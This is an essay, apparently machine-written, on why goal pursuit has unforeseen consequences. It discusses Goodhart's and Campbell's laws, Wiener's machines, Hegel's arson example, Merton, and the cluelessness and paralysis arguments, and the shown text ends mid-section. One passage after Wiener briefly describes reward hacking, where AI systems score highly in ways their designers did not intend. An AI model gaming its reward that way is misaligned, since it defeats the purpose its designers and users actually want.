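# Why the pursuit of goals has unforeseen consequences

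## What is claimed about aims and their effects

Unforeseen consequences are results that the person or organisation taking an action did not expect. Philosophers and economists noticed long ago that purposeful action produces many of them, and in 1936 the sociologist Robert Merton tried to study them systematically. A related problem is that many goals are hard to observe, so people pursue a number that stands in for the goal, and the number can rise while the goal gets no closer or even further away. Engineers who build artificial intelligence (AI) systems face both problems, because they often train a system by having it raise a numerical score.

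In an invented example, a small town's education authority wants the children at its school to read well and to keep reading after they leave. This is its aim, the outcome that an agent or the designer of a system wants. The authority cannot track what former pupils read at thirty, so it tests pupils at age eleven, publishes the school's average score and ties part of the budget to it. The score is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the aim. The head teacher responds by moving hours from music to test practice.

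### Four questions about a result

We can ask of any consequence whether anyone intended it, whether anyone foresaw it, whether it is welcome and how it came about. Everyday talk of "unintended consequences" treats the first three questions as one, but they can easily have different answers. The head teacher knows that cutting music hours will harm the choir, and regrets it, but cuts them anyway. The choir's decline is unintended, because it was no part of the aim, but the head foresaw it.

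An unanticipated consequence is one that the agent did not foresee, and it may be welcome. For example, the practice sessions might reveal that one boy cannot see the board, so he gets glasses. House prices near the school might also rise with the published scores, which nobody at the authority had thought about. This would please owners but not tenants, and local estate agents may have expected it. So anyone who calls a consequence welcome or foreseen needs to say who welcomed or foresaw it.

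How a result came about matters most to anyone who wants to prevent it. Some unforeseen results are side effects, which are changes in the world that come with pursuing an aim but are not part of it. For example, the town's amateur orchestra has always found its young players at the school, and six years after the cut it has no cellists. This would have happened even if the test measured reading perfectly.

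Other unforeseen consequences come from how progress toward a goal is measured. For example, teachers notice that the reading test always consists of short passages with multiple-choice questions, so they drill exactly that. Scores go up, but pupils stop finishing books and get worse at understanding anything longer than a page. This is called proxy failure, where pushing the proxy (test scores) further harms the aim (reading ability).

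Pursuing a goal can also change the pursuer in unforeseen ways. Teachers who took the job because they loved books come to sort children into "safe" and "borderline", and when the authority finally abolishes the test, they ask for a new one. These are changed ends, meaning that the pursuit itself shifts what the pursuer is disposed to seek. The kinds of surprise sometimes overlap, since the school cut music because of the measure and the harm fell on the world outside. Distinguishing them is still useful, because a better test would stop the drilling but do nothing for the orchestra.

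### Goodhart's remark about money

Goodhart's law, the best-known statement about measures, came out of central banking. The economist Charles Goodhart describes its origin in an encyclopedia entry, *Goodhart's law* (2018). In the early 1970s, central banks wanted to control inflation and chose the quantity of money as a more manageable target. Statisticians measure this quantity in several ways, and each measure is called a "monetary aggregate". Each country picked the aggregate that had shown the most stable relationship with national income in money terms, and hence with inflation. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdown seemed worst for the aggregates that the banks had picked.

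Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England, claimed at a conference in Sydney in July 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it in order to control something. The Reserve Bank of Australia, which held the conference, traces the first reference to this claim to his paper on British monetary management. Goodhart writes that he meant it as a "humorous, throwaway line" and had only limited observation behind it.

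"Regularity" meant something exact here. Economists at the Bank had fitted equations for how much money people and firms would want to hold. Hacche, in *The demand for money in the United Kingdom*, estimated a set of them from data for 1963 to 1971. In simplified form, the stock of money M in quarter t depends on real income Y, the price level P, an interest rate r and the stock one quarter earlier:

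ln Mₜ = b₀ + b₁ ln Yₜ + b₂ ln Pₜ + b₃ ln(1 + rₜ) + γ ln Mₜ₋₁

The last term is there because holders adjust only part of the way in one quarter. If the equations had remained valid, about 95 per cent of later outcomes should have fallen within two standard errors of the forecasts. Hacche tested them on the ten quarters from late 1971 to early 1974. For M3, a broad aggregate that includes interest-bearing deposits, the forecast was too low nine times, and in eight of those quarters the error exceeded two standard errors. For the narrow aggregate, M1, only two of the ten errors were that large.

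The meaning of "control" had changed in between. Until 1971 the authorities limited bank lending with direct ceilings, and the large banks ran a cartel that fixed their interest rates. A reform called Competition and Credit Control ended both. The Bank now intended to use interest rates, dealings in government debt and "special deposits", which it could require banks to place with it. Goodhart (2014) recalls in *Competition and Credit Control* that banks competing for market share then raised the rates they paid on deposits and kept their lending rates low. Under the cartel the gap between the two rates had been constant, so the old data could not show what effect a change in it would have.

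At times in 1972 and 1973 the gap turned negative. A company could then profit by borrowing from a bank and depositing the loan, which increased both lending and M3. An internal study attributed perhaps a third of the unforecast lending in one half-year to this "merry-go-round". The Bank called for special deposits to reduce the banks' funds, but this narrowed the gap further and made matters worse. Steele (1999) argues more generally in *What is Goodhart's Law?* that such regularities may be genuine and still depend heavily on the institutions of the period that produced the data.

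The British episode supports the law less strongly than its fame suggests. Nobody gained from raising M3 itself; the companies wanted the interest. M3 also included the very deposits that the reform had freed banks to compete for, so it would probably have grown faster than the equations predicted whether or not officials used it to guide policy. Goodhart himself foresaw part of the trouble. In February 1971 he advised his colleagues at the Bank to concentrate on M1, because the reform would make M3 misleading. The paper that went to the Treasury toned down this advice, and the shift to M1 never happened. Goodhart says he did not foresee that the banks would squeeze their own margins.

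### How the remark became a saying

Others made similar observations at about the same time, including the American social scientist Donald Campbell in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976). Ravitch (2012) quotes the key sentence in *What Is Campbell's Law?*. Campbell argues that the more weight a quantitative social indicator carries in decisions, the stronger the temptation to tamper with it, and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt" the activity it is meant to monitor. He therefore makes two claims, while Goodhart made one. In the school example, Campbell's claims are that the scores become less trustworthy and that the teaching gets worse.

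Campbell presented a version of the paper in Hungary in May 1974, more than a year before Sydney, but this does not show that the version contained the sentence. In *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, Manheim (2020) credits Campbell with the earlier discovery and treats Goodhart's as independent.

Readers of Campbell disagree about what to conclude from his law. Ravitch, a historian of education, uses it to explain why high-stakes testing promotes cheating and a narrower curriculum. The Fordham Institute, an American education think tank, objects that Campbell thought measurement essential and that schools can take concrete steps to keep the numbers reliable. Campbell accepted that achievement tests may be valuable indicators where teaching is normal, but he doubted that they would remain so under pressure.

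In his 1975 article *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B*, the management scholar Steven Kerr describes organisations that reward one kind of behaviour while wanting another. The town's education authority, for example, rewards scores but hopes to produce readers. Such a reward can fail without any statistical relationship breaking down, because it may have encouraged the wrong behaviour from the start.

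The familiar wording of Goodhart's law came two decades later, from critics of audit. Hoskin (1996), in *The ‘awful idea of accountability’*, stated the law as the rule that every measure which becomes a target "becomes a bad measure". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, following Hoskin as McIntyre (2000) notes, put it more neatly: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." She was discussing the inspection of British universities, in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), and took her example from examinations. Once everybody expects an upper-second degree, the grade does little to distinguish students. This can happen without cheating, even if students have learned more than ever.

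By then the saying had moved some way from monetary policy. Goodhart was describing a relationship between two quantities that stopped holding, whereas Strathern's sentence is about a single measure and the people it grades. Goodhart seems content with the wider use, and *Goodhart's law* adds that authorities that have set a target want to show success, so they may ignore manipulation when they notice it. An education authority that has just announced record scores has little desire to investigate how the school got them.

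### Wiener on machines and purposes

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who named cybernetics (the study of control in organisms and machines), raised the same worry about machines before Goodhart's remark, in a Chicago lecture in December 1959 and then in the journal *Science*. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) attacked the common assumption that a machine can produce only what people put into it. Its evidence was a checkers program that rated each possible move by a weighted sum of factors such as pieces gained and mobility. From time to time the program stopped playing and used its record to find the weights that best matched the games it had won. After ten to twenty hours of this, it could beat the person who had programmed it, and its tactics could be quite unforeseen.

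Wiener thought speed made this dangerous, because people might not understand what a machine was doing until it had finished. An off switch does not solve the problem, because the owner must also know when to use it. Wiener compared an owner who doesn't know this to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who falls because he cannot feel where his limbs are.

Wiener argued that if people cannot step in before a machine's action is complete, they had better be sure that they have given it "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it". He imagined a bottle factory whose program maximises productivity. Its owner goes bankrupt with a mountain of unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener warned that a machine that learned strategy from war games might likewise win on points but lose the country,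 if the rules of the game did not match what the country wanted.

Of Wiener's examples, only the checkers program existed. The bottle factory and the war machine were thought experiments, and he otherwise relied on fables such as the sorcerer's apprentice, which show that the failure is conceivable but not how often it happens. In the factory example, an incomplete instruction is enough to cause the failure if a process carries it out thoroughly and the owner isn't watching. Nobody has to cheat or change their behaviour in response to a target, as teachers and bankers do.

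Later writers use "optimisation pressure" to mean how hard a process searches for outcomes that score well on its proxy. Developers now train many AI systems with a reward, a number that the training process pushes upward. These writers call it "reward hacking" when a system gets a high reward in a way its designers did not want.

### A weak claim and a strong one

It is easy to argue for one claim about aims and conclude another. The weak claim is that every pursuit of an aim has some effects that the pursuer did not foresee. This is hard to doubt. A school timetable, for example, has effects for decades, and no head teacher could list them all. But the claim leaves open whether the unforeseen effects are bad or large, and whether trying harder makes them worse. General argument is the right way to support it, because no survey could trace every effect of every action and examples can only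 illustrate it. Hegel and other philosophers have offered such arguments.

The strong claim is that, beyond some point, pursuing a proxy harder sets back the aim. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms behind the law and describes people relying on a metric until further optimisation is "ineffective or harmful". These are different outcomes, as the school example can show. Suppose a researcher gives pupils a second reading test, for which nobody prepares them. The numbers are invented.

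| Hours of test practice a week | Official score | Second test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 60 |
| 2 | 68 | 65 |
| 4 | 74 | 65 |
| 6 | 79 | 62 |
| 8 | 83 | 56 |

The first two hours of practice improve the children's reading, though by less than the official score suggests. The next two hours add nothing. Beyond four hours, more practice makes their reading worse, and this is where proxy failure begins. At six hours the children still read better than they would with no practice, but at eight they read worse. A critic who says that the target "made things worse" should therefore specify the comparison, because at six hours the remedy is to practise less, while at eight even stopping practice altogether would be an improvement. These effects may be foreseen, since the head may know all the figures and choose eight hours for the sake of the budget.

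An inspector who looks only at the official figures sees unbroken progress. Evidence for the strong claim therefore requires a separate measure of the aim, one that nobody is under pressure to improve, taken at several levels of effort. The British money figures show a regularity failing, but they don't provide such a measure. Goodhart also leaves open how much of the inflation that followed, which peaked above 25 per cent, came from money and how much from oil prices and wage indexation. Even a clear case would show only that proxy failure can happen. People mostly retell the stories of targets that went wrong, so learning how often this happens requires a set of targets that were not chosen for having failed.

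## Philosophical arguments that actions exceed their intentions

In *Hegel's Philosophy of History*, the text of lectures he gave in the 1820s, the German philosopher Hegel uses a case of arson to show that an action can do more than the person doing it intends. Out of revenge, a man sets fire to the house of someone who injured him. He only holds a small flame to a small piece of a beam, but that piece is part of a longer beam connected to the rest of the woodwork, and other houses stand close by. The fire spreads, destroys the property of people he had no quarrel with and perhaps kills several of them.

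Hegel adds that the deed is also a crime, which brings punishment. The man may not have thought of this at the time, and he certainly did not want it.

### What the arsonist did not intend

The burnt district, like the orchestra's missing cellists, is a side effect. The fire spreads by cause and effect, through further events that happen later and in other places, and that depend on the weather and on how close together the houses stand. After a week of rain, the same flame might have scorched only one beam.

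Setting the beam alight is already the crime, even if a servant puts the fire out a minute later, because the law forbids setting fire to other people's houses and this is what the man is doing. Someone who knew everything about wind and dry timber could predict the whole course of the fire and still not know that it was a crime unless he also knew the law. The punishment comes later, but judges impose it because of the kind of act it was, and they could do so if only one beam had burned. Hegel writes that the deed itself entails punishment. This is plausible if he means that the man is now liable to it, but it is too strong as a prediction, since some arsonists escape.

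Hegel uses the example of the fire "only to impress" on his audience that a simple act may involve more than the agent intends or is aware of. A single fire is enough to establish that, but not to support his introductory claim that human actions in history *commonly* produce a result beyond what people aim at. For that, he would need some idea of how often actions produce no such result.

### Whether the example needs Hegel's view of history

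Hegel used the example to support a much larger thesis, that reason governs the world and history is therefore a rational process in which humanity becomes conscious of its freedom. He thought that individuals who pursue their own interests unknowingly serve a broader purpose. Caesar, for example, fought to keep his position, his honour and his safety. Because his opponents controlled the provinces, defeating them made him sole ruler of the empire, which Hegel regarded as a necessary step in the history of Rome and of the world. Hegel called this "the cunning of reason", meaning that reason achieves its ends through human passions, while the people who have those passions suffer for it. Caesar's enemies murdered him, Alexander died young and Napoleon was exiled to St Helena.

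The arson example doesn't depend on this. Even if history has no direction, the beam is still part of the house and the law still forbids burning it. The fire is also a rather poor illustration of the cunning of reason, because it doesn't appear to advance anything.

Another of Hegel's examples fits the thesis better. Builders use fire to melt iron, wind to blow the fire and water to turn wheels, and the finished house then keeps out the wind and the rain. In the same way, he thinks, people's passions build up a society whose laws restrain those passions. But a builder intends the house, and Hegel's critics doubt that history has anything comparable. He replies that philosophy has already proved the point and that the course of history bears it out. A long list of unintended results would not confirm the thesis, however, because a historian who knows how things turned out can always pick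 the results that seem to lead toward a goal. A reader who rejects the thesis can still accept the point of the arson example, that an action can exceed its intention.

### One event under many descriptions

Twentieth-century philosophers explained more clearly how a person can commit a crime without intending to. Elizabeth Anscombe argued in *Intention* (1957) that an action has many true descriptions and is intentional only under some of them. In her example, a man moves his arm up and down to work a pump, which fills a house's tank with water that someone else has poisoned. If he does not know about the poison, he is intentionally pumping water but not intentionally poisoning anyone, even though the pumping and the poisoning are the same action.

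Donald Davidson made a similar point in 1963 about a man who flips a switch when he comes home. This turns on the light, illuminates the room and alerts a prowler the man does not know is there. Davidson held that the man has done one thing, which we can describe in four ways. Some philosophers count four actions instead, but they agree that he did not alert the prowler intentionally.

Joel Feinberg named a related habit of speech the "accordion effect". We can squeeze a description of what someone did down to a movement of his hand, or stretch it to include the results. We can say that the arsonist moved his hand, lit a beam, burned a house or burned a district. Each broader description includes more of the results, but his own contribution stays the same.

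The description "He committed a crime" does not belong in this series, because it relates the deed to a law and adds no later event. Similarly, a head teacher who moves hours from music to test practice may be breaking the music teacher's contract, whatever happens to the choir. So some unintended results need no long chain of causes, and we can find them by looking at the rules that apply to the act.

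Laitinen and Sandis show in *Hegel on Purpose* that Hegel drew a similar distinction in the *Philosophy of Right*. He uses "deed" for every change a person's will brings about, such as breaking a vase while trying to open a window. "Action" covers only the parts of the deed that belonged to the person's purpose. Oedipus knowingly struck down a man but did not know the man was his father. Killing his father was therefore part of his deed but not of his action, and Hegel thinks nobody can accuse Oedipus of parricide.

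Hegel holds people responsible for effects they did not foresee if a thinking person would have expected them, because excusing people for such effects would mean treating them like children. Yet he also writes that people have a right to answer only for what their purpose contained. Laitinen and Sandis compare six ways of resolving this apparent contradiction. On any of them, an arsonist who says he never thought about the neighbouring houses has a poor excuse, because even if he did not anticipate that the fire would spread, he could have done so with a few seconds' thought about the beam he was lighting.

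### How an action can produce new aims

Hegel remarks that the arsonist's deed recoils on him, by which he means the punishment. An action can also affect its author by changing what he wants. The German psychologist Wilhelm Wundt introduced this idea in his *Ethics* of 1886 and called it the "heterogony of ends", although some historians think that the Italian philosopher Giambattista Vico anticipated it. Wundt observed that the effects of a voluntary action go somewhat beyond its motive. The person experiences these effects, and they give him new motives. He acts on those, which has further effects that he did not plan, and so on.

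Suppose a woman joins a choir because a friend sings in it. She discovers that she enjoys performing, takes lessons and joins a second choir. When the friend moves away, she keeps singing. She foresaw none of this when she joined, even though nothing has gone wrong.

A new goal may be only a means to an old end. A cat chasing a mouse may briefly aim to get round a chair, but it still wants the mouse and will lose interest in the chair as soon as the mouse is gone. The singer's new aim, however, survives the loss of the one that led to it. The same test applies to the teachers who asked for a new exam after the authority had abolished the old one. Their ends had changed if they had come to care about the scores themselves, but only their methods had changed if they just wanted a way to find out which children needed help.

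Wundt offered the heterogony of ends as a general principle of mental life, which seems too strong. People can repeat a routine action, such as brushing their teeth, for decades without any visible change in their goals. The principle also gives no way to predict what the new motive will be.

### Lenman on the distant future

The effects discussed so far appear within days or years, but James Lenman's paper *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000) concerns the effects of an action over centuries. Lenman argues against consequentialism, the moral theory that the right action is the one with the best consequences. Shiller quotes Lenman's best-known example in *Chance and the dissipation of our acts' effects*. Around 100 BC, a bandit named Richard raids a village in what is now southern Germany. He kills everyone except a pregnant woman, Angie, whom he spares on a whim. Angie is an ancestor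 of Adolf Hitler, so Richard's decision to spare her eventually leads to the deaths of the millions of people Hitler killed.

Richard's act was "identity-affecting", meaning that it changed who was born, and more ordinary acts can do the same. Which child a couple has depends on which sperm reaches the egg, and a short delay is enough to change that. Holding up someone who will conceive a child later that day is therefore identity-affecting, as is killing or sparing a future parent. The new child will go on to hold up other people and have children of its own, so the differences multiply from one generation to the next.

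MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"* (2009) set out the argument in steps. Many of the most important actions are identity-affecting, meaning that they change who is born, and a great many trivial actions help to cause them. The foreseeable consequences of all these actions are therefore "a drop in the ocean" of their actual consequences. If the right action is the one with the best actual consequences, we can hardly ever tell whether someone acted rightly. This would be true even of Hitler's decision to begin the Holocaust, which was identity-affecting on an enormous scale. But we know that decision was wrong, so consequentialism must be false.

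In *The Paralysis Argument*, MacAskill and Mogensen (2019) estimate when an action is likely to change who is born. If people have on average one child in a lifetime, an action that alters 700,000 days in people's lives, however slightly, has probably altered a conception. They infer that some trips to the supermarket have no such effect, though each carries a significant risk of one. The 700,000-day figure looks far too cautious on their own assumption, because it equals about 24 lifetimes of eighty years. They add that a small disturbance to someone's day may also disturb all the days after it.

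Some earlier philosophers thought that distant effects become too small to matter. G. E. Moore suggested this tentatively in 1903, and in 1973 J. J. C. Smart compared such effects to the furthest ripples on a pond. Greaves rejects the comparison in *Cluelessness*. If she stops on her way home to help an old lady across the road, she slightly delays both of them and everyone whose path they cross, and as a result a different child is conceived somewhere. Many of that child's actions will matter more than helping the old lady across the road did, and the number of people affected grows with each generation.

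### Cancelling in fact and in expectation

Another suggestion is that the good and bad effects cancel out. Suppose that an action has n distant effects, each of which makes the world one unit better or one unit worse, independently and with equal probability. Let Sₙ be their sum. There will be about as many good effects as bad ones, but the sum will rarely be zero. For large n its average size, ignoring the sign, is approximately

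E|Sₙ| ≈ √(2n/π)

If each distant effect of an action is independently as likely to be one unit good as one unit bad, the total differs from zero by an average of about 8 units for 100 effects and about 80 units for 10,000. With 10,000 effects, exact cancellation happens only about once in 125 cases. If helping an old lady is worth one unit, the distant effects of helping her will almost certainly outweigh that benefit, and they are as likely to be bad as good. Greaves concludes that we can never be much more than 50 per cent confident that one action will turn out better than another.

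The average of the sum with its sign, however, is zero no matter how many effects there are, and someone choosing between actions can use this average. The expected value of an action is the average value of its possible results, with each result weighted by its probability. Greaves points out that for every story in which helping the old lady leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible story in which walking past her does. If we give both stories the same probability, they add nothing to the case for either choice. The choice then depends on the good that the person deciding can foresee, so she should help. Similarly, a gambler who bets a pound on each of 10,000 tosses of a fair coin will probably end with a sizeable gain or loss, but he has no reason to prefer heads.

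Lenman anticipated this reply and objected that it relies on the principle of indifference, the rule that we should give two possibilities the same probability when we have no more reason to believe one than the other. Without restrictions, the rule leads to contradictions. Suppose we know only that a book's cover is a single colour. Either it is red or it is not, so the probability of red is one half. But if we list ten possible colours, including red, the probability of red is one tenth.

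Greaves accepts that the unrestricted rule is false and that she cannot yet say how to restrict it. But she notes that people rely on some version of it all the time, including when they use medical trials to judge whether a treatment works. The two stories about the dictator also match in every detail, unlike "red" and "not red". Her answer seems right for this case, because someone who thought that helping old ladies was nine times as likely to produce dictators as ignoring them would need a reason.

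Other replies do not depend on exact cancellation. MIT OpenCourseWare's notes observe that a human life does not become less valuable because other lives may also be at stake. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, which shares the title *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* with Lenman's paper, similarly argues that high stakes nobody can see do not change ordinary judgements of expected value. Dorsey (2012), in *Consequentialism, metaphysical realism and the argument from cluelessness*, argues that cluelessness should trouble consequentialists no more than scepticism troubles people who believe in an external world. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because we have no evidence that the external world is an illusion, but we have good evidence from biology that small delays change who is born.

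### When the distant effects do not mirror each other

Greaves calls cases like that of the old lady "simple cluelessness" and considers them harmless. She is more concerned about "complex cluelessness", where we have some reasons to think an action's distant effects would tend to be better than the alternative's, other reasons to think they would tend to be worse, and no clear way to weigh these reasons.

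Her main example is a donation to a charity that distributes bednets against malaria. Charity evaluators estimate how many deaths of children under five the nets prevent. But preventing these deaths also affects the size of the population, because the survivors will have children and because birth rates respond to child mortality. There are serious arguments both for and against a larger population, and they are not symmetrical, so they do not simply cancel out. Emily Clough has raised another worry, that foreign money for health care may make governments less inclined to provide it themselves.

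Some invented numbers show why this matters. Suppose the nets do 10 units of direct good. Their indirect effects will add 40 units with probability p, and otherwise they will subtract 40. The expected value of the donation is then

10 + 40p − 40(1 − p) = 80p − 30

If p is exactly one half, the indirect effects cancel out, as in the case of the old lady, and the expected value is 10 units. But if the evidence is compatible with any p from 0.3 to 0.7, the expected value could be anything from −6 to 26 units, and the donation may be a mistake.

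The donor could settle on a value of p and act on it. Greaves explores the idea that a rational person should instead keep the whole range in mind, and she compares three rules for acting on it. A liberal rule forbids an action only if some alternative is better for every value of p in the range. On this rule the donor may give or not give. A restrictive rule forbids an action if some alternative is better for even one value, which makes both giving and not giving wrong. A third rule leaves it indeterminate whether giving is permissible. Greaves finds this the most promising, because it may explain why such choices feel more uncomfortable than a choice between two options we know are equally good. However, she is unsure how deep the problem goes, because decisions about whether to have children or give up caffeine have the same structure, and most people learn to live with that.

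*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than Greaves believes. One reason to take this seriously is that the symmetry in simple cases depends on how little we know. If we learn that the old lady is a judge on her way to court, we can think of reasons why her arriving on time would tend to make things better or worse. The more we learn, the fewer stories about the consequences have an exact counterpart.

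### The paralysis argument

Consequentialists give equal weight to a harm and a benefit of the same size, but many people do not. They think killing someone needs more justification than saving someone, and that killing is worse than letting die. MacAskill and Mogensen argue that distant effects cause even more trouble for this view.

MacAskill and Mogensen ask us to imagine a pair of enchanted dice in a sealed box. If you shake the box and the total is below average, you save a life. If it is average or higher, you kill someone. Either way, you receive a dollar. Most people who think harm counts for more than benefit would refuse to shake the box. MacAskill and Mogensen believe driving to the supermarket is much the same. An average American motorist has three or four accidents in a lifetime, and about three accidents in a thousand are fatal. So some of the people who exist because of your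 trip will kill others on the road, and some people who would otherwise have done so will never exist.

It helps to write this down in simplified form. Suppose an action eventually causes N deaths and prevents N others. A consequentialist's total is zero. Someone who gives each death he causes a weight of w, and each life he saves a weight of 1, gets

N − wN = −(w − 1)N

Whenever w is greater than 1, this is negative, and its size grows in proportion to the number of people affected. The weight need not be extreme. *Deontology, the Paralysis Argument, and altruistic longtermism* describes a view on which we may not kill one person to save three but may do so to save billions. If w is 4, a thousand deaths and a thousand rescues already count like the loss of 3,000 lives, far more than a trip to the supermarket can justify. If you sit still at home, some people will still die and others will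 survive, but you will only have allowed this, so the extra weight does not apply. It therefore seems that you should do as little as possible.

MacAskill and Mogensen think the conclusion is absurd and discredits the principles behind it. They discuss six replies and find none convincing.

Lenman thinks we should disregard effects that even a conscientious person could not foresee. MacAskill and Mogensen reply that this would be reckless if "unforeseeable" means "improbable". Suppose a button gives you a small benefit but might kill one person, and the chance is just low enough to ignore. If you learned that it had the same chance of killing a million people, you would surely think again. This is a good objection to a fixed probability threshold. It is less effective against someone who ignores distant deaths because he has no evidence linking them to driving rather than to staying at home.

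Another reply is that we are not responsible for harm that results from other people's free choices. The driver who kills someone in 2090 made his own decisions. MacAskill and Mogensen answer with the case of an arms trader who could sell weapons to a murderous dictator. It would be wrong to sell them, even though the dictator will do the killing and could buy the weapons elsewhere. But the trader knows what his customer plans to do, while the shopper knows nothing about the driver in 2090. The case shows that other people's choices do not always excuse us, but not that they never do.

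One can also defend the trip to the supermarket by saying that nobody could reasonably have objected to it beforehand. It was as likely to help any given person as to harm them, and the shopper gets her milk. MacAskill and Mogensen compare this to a town that considers buying a special ambulance, whose computer will run over a pedestrian whenever this is necessary to get a larger number of patients to hospital. Everyone in the town might be safer with this ambulance, but MacAskill and Mogensen think it would be wrong to use it. Ordinary ambulances also kill a pedestrian now and then, but I am not aware of anyone who objects to them. The special ambulance seems wrong because its makers designed it to run people down.

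Sitting still may also count as doing something, and this is the reply that causes MacAskill and Mogensen the most difficulty. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett imagines an earthquake that throws you on top of another person, who will suffocate unless you move. If you stay where you are, you do more than let her die. Staying at home likewise leads to a particular future, with its own victims, that would not have happened if you had gone out. MacAskill and Mogensen answer that inactivity normally counts as allowing and that the earthquake is an exception, but they admit they are not completely confident that their argument supports immobility.

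Their preferred solution is to act for the sake of the distant future, for example by trying to prevent a catastrophic pandemic, because such an action has long-term benefits to weigh against the long-term harms. But this permits only actions of that kind, so a person would have to devote practically her whole life to posterity. Whether or not we accept this, the argument gives us reason to be wary of counting every harm to which an action contributes. Engineers who try to penalise AI systems for their side effects face a similar problem.

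### Why more effects need not mean worse effects

An action can have countless unintended effects without having large ones. Shiller argues that if the world contains a lot of real chance, the effects of ordinary actions soon fade. Putting the three of diamonds on top of a deck doesn't affect which card you are likely to draw after a fair shuffle. The generations between Richard and Hitler may have worked like a shuffle. Richard made Hitler's birth possible by sparing Angie, but he may not have changed the probability that someone *like* Hitler would be born.

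Shiller measures an effect by adding up how much the probability of each outcome changes and dividing by two. If a way of tossing a coin gives heads 60 per cent of the time, the shift from a fair toss is 0.1. Buying a certain cereal would have a massive effect if it shifted the probability of a genocide in the next century by 0.02. But Shiller expects ordinary choices to cause far smaller shifts, because each choice leaves a vast number of possible futures open, and two large random samples from the same population resemble each other closely.

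This depends on two assumptions. The first is that the world contains enough real chance, which nobody has established. The second is that ordinary actions select among the possible futures roughly as if at random. That is reasonable for choosing a breakfast cereal, but much less so for a policy that a government pursues for twenty years, because the policy is meant to make some futures more likely than others.

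The distant effects of an action may also not have a definite size. To measure an effect, we must compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise. Suppose you helped the old lady when you could have gone to the pub. Hájek (2024), in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, thinks there is no truth of the matter about whether the next coin tossed would have landed heads if you had gone to the pub, or about which child would have been conceived next. He thinks determinism would not help, because "going to the pub" does not specify the millisecond at which you would have arrived, and the rest of history may depend on it. If he is right, Lenman's claim that distant effects outweigh near ones is at best a claim about probabilities. The burning of the district does not raise this difficulty, since we can be confident that without the flame the houses would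 have been standing the next morning.

Even large effects may be good. Richard could just as easily have spared an ancestor of the doctor who discovered a vaccine. We know too little to rule out disasters, but also too little to expect more disasters than blessings. The paralysis argument also assumes as many rescues as deaths, and reaches its gloomier conclusion only by giving the deaths more weight.

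An effect that someone failed to foresee may still have been foreseeable. The arsonist could have looked at the neighbouring houses. Merton tried to explain why people overlook such effects, which is a question about human beings that no argument about the distant future can settle.

Someone who claims that pursuing a goal harder tends to do harm therefore has to explain why the unintended effects would be bad more often than good. In the school's case, the obvious explanation is that the head teacher takes the extra hours of test practice from subjects that nobody tests.

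## Merton's account of why consequences are not foreseen

In *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action* (1936), Robert Merton wanted to list the things that prevent people from foreseeing the consequences of their actions. The article contains no data. Merton observed that many writers, from Machiavelli to Max Weber, had touched on the problem, but often as a matter of theology. A believer who attributes a surprising result to Providence has no reason to look for another cause.

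Merton warned readers not to equate unforeseen results with undesirable ones. An unforeseen result may please the person who caused it, like the school's discovery that a boy needed glasses. The article therefore explains why people fail to foresee results, and mostly leaves open whether those results will be bad.

### Two problems of method

Before explaining why a result was unforeseen, a researcher has to show that the action caused it. Merton counted as consequences, strictly speaking, only the parts of the later situation that would not have occurred without the action. He asked how far Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol from 1920 to 1933, was responsible for the spread of organised crime. Gangs made money from illegal drink, but some of them would have existed anyway. Merton offered no general method and thought researchers must solve the problem separately for each case. For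 the school that cut its music lessons, a researcher could compare a neighbouring town whose school kept them. If the orchestra there has no cellists either, the cut probably did not cause the shortage.

The researcher also has to find out what the person was trying to do. Merton's example is a rider who is thrown from his horse and then says he was simply dismounting. Governments can likewise claim that they intended a result they did not expect. Merton thought the difficulty was smaller for organisations, because they usually have to state their goals, though the statements are not always true. His test was whether the action, the situation, the supposed purpose and what we know of the person make sense together. This works well for the rider but less well for a ministry with a dozen departments, where several purposes may explain the same decision equally well.

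### Not knowing enough

Merton agreed that ignorance is one reason people fail to foresee consequences, but he pointed out that this explanation can be empty. "If we had known enough, we would have foreseen it" is a tautology, because "enough" means enough to foresee it. The statement is true of every surprise, so it does not explain any of them. It becomes informative only when it names the missing fact. For example, an arsonist may not have known that the beam he lit was connected to the rest of the house.

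One reason for real ignorance is that the same act has different results on different occasions. Suppose a head teacher knows that an extra hour of reading practice raised scores by an average of three points in 200 other schools. In some schools it raised scores by ten points, and in others it lowered them. She can estimate the odds for her own school but cannot predict the result. Past cases are a guide only if they resemble the present one, and no two schools are quite alike.

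Merton also discussed chance, calling a result fortuitous if even a rough prediction would require exact knowledge of a great many details. He quoted the mathematician Henri Poincaré on how small initial differences can produce very large ones later. A short delay, for example, can change which child a couple conceives. Merton suggested distinguishing chance from ordinary ignorance, which depends on what people currently know. *The “Merton Classification” in Sociology of the Unintended and Unexpected* (Mica, 2015) accordingly lists complexity as a separate source of surprise.

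Even when the facts are available, finding them takes time and energy that people need for other things. An emergency may leave no time at all. Merton thought some people used these constraints as an excuse for acting without thinking, but he accepted that no one should wait indefinitely for certainty. He mentioned Hamlet as a warning against too much forethought.

The economist Albert Hirschman gives a more practical example in The American Prospect. Some American reformers wanted to take child support directly from the wages of absent fathers. Someone circulated a memorandum listing everything that might go wrong. Men might press pregnant partners to have abortions, take jobs that paid in cash, or move to another state under a new name. Hirschman thought it was right to consider these possibilities, but noted that reformers learn very little from such a list about how often they would happen.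 He recommended that reformers stop searching when the drawbacks of further search outweigh its benefits. However, they have to guess the benefits before they know what they would find.

### Mistakes and old habits

People can also go wrong even when they have the relevant facts. Merton noted that they can make mistakes at any stage of an action. A gardener may misjudge her soil, expect the wrong weather, choose an unsuitable plant or sow the seeds too deep.

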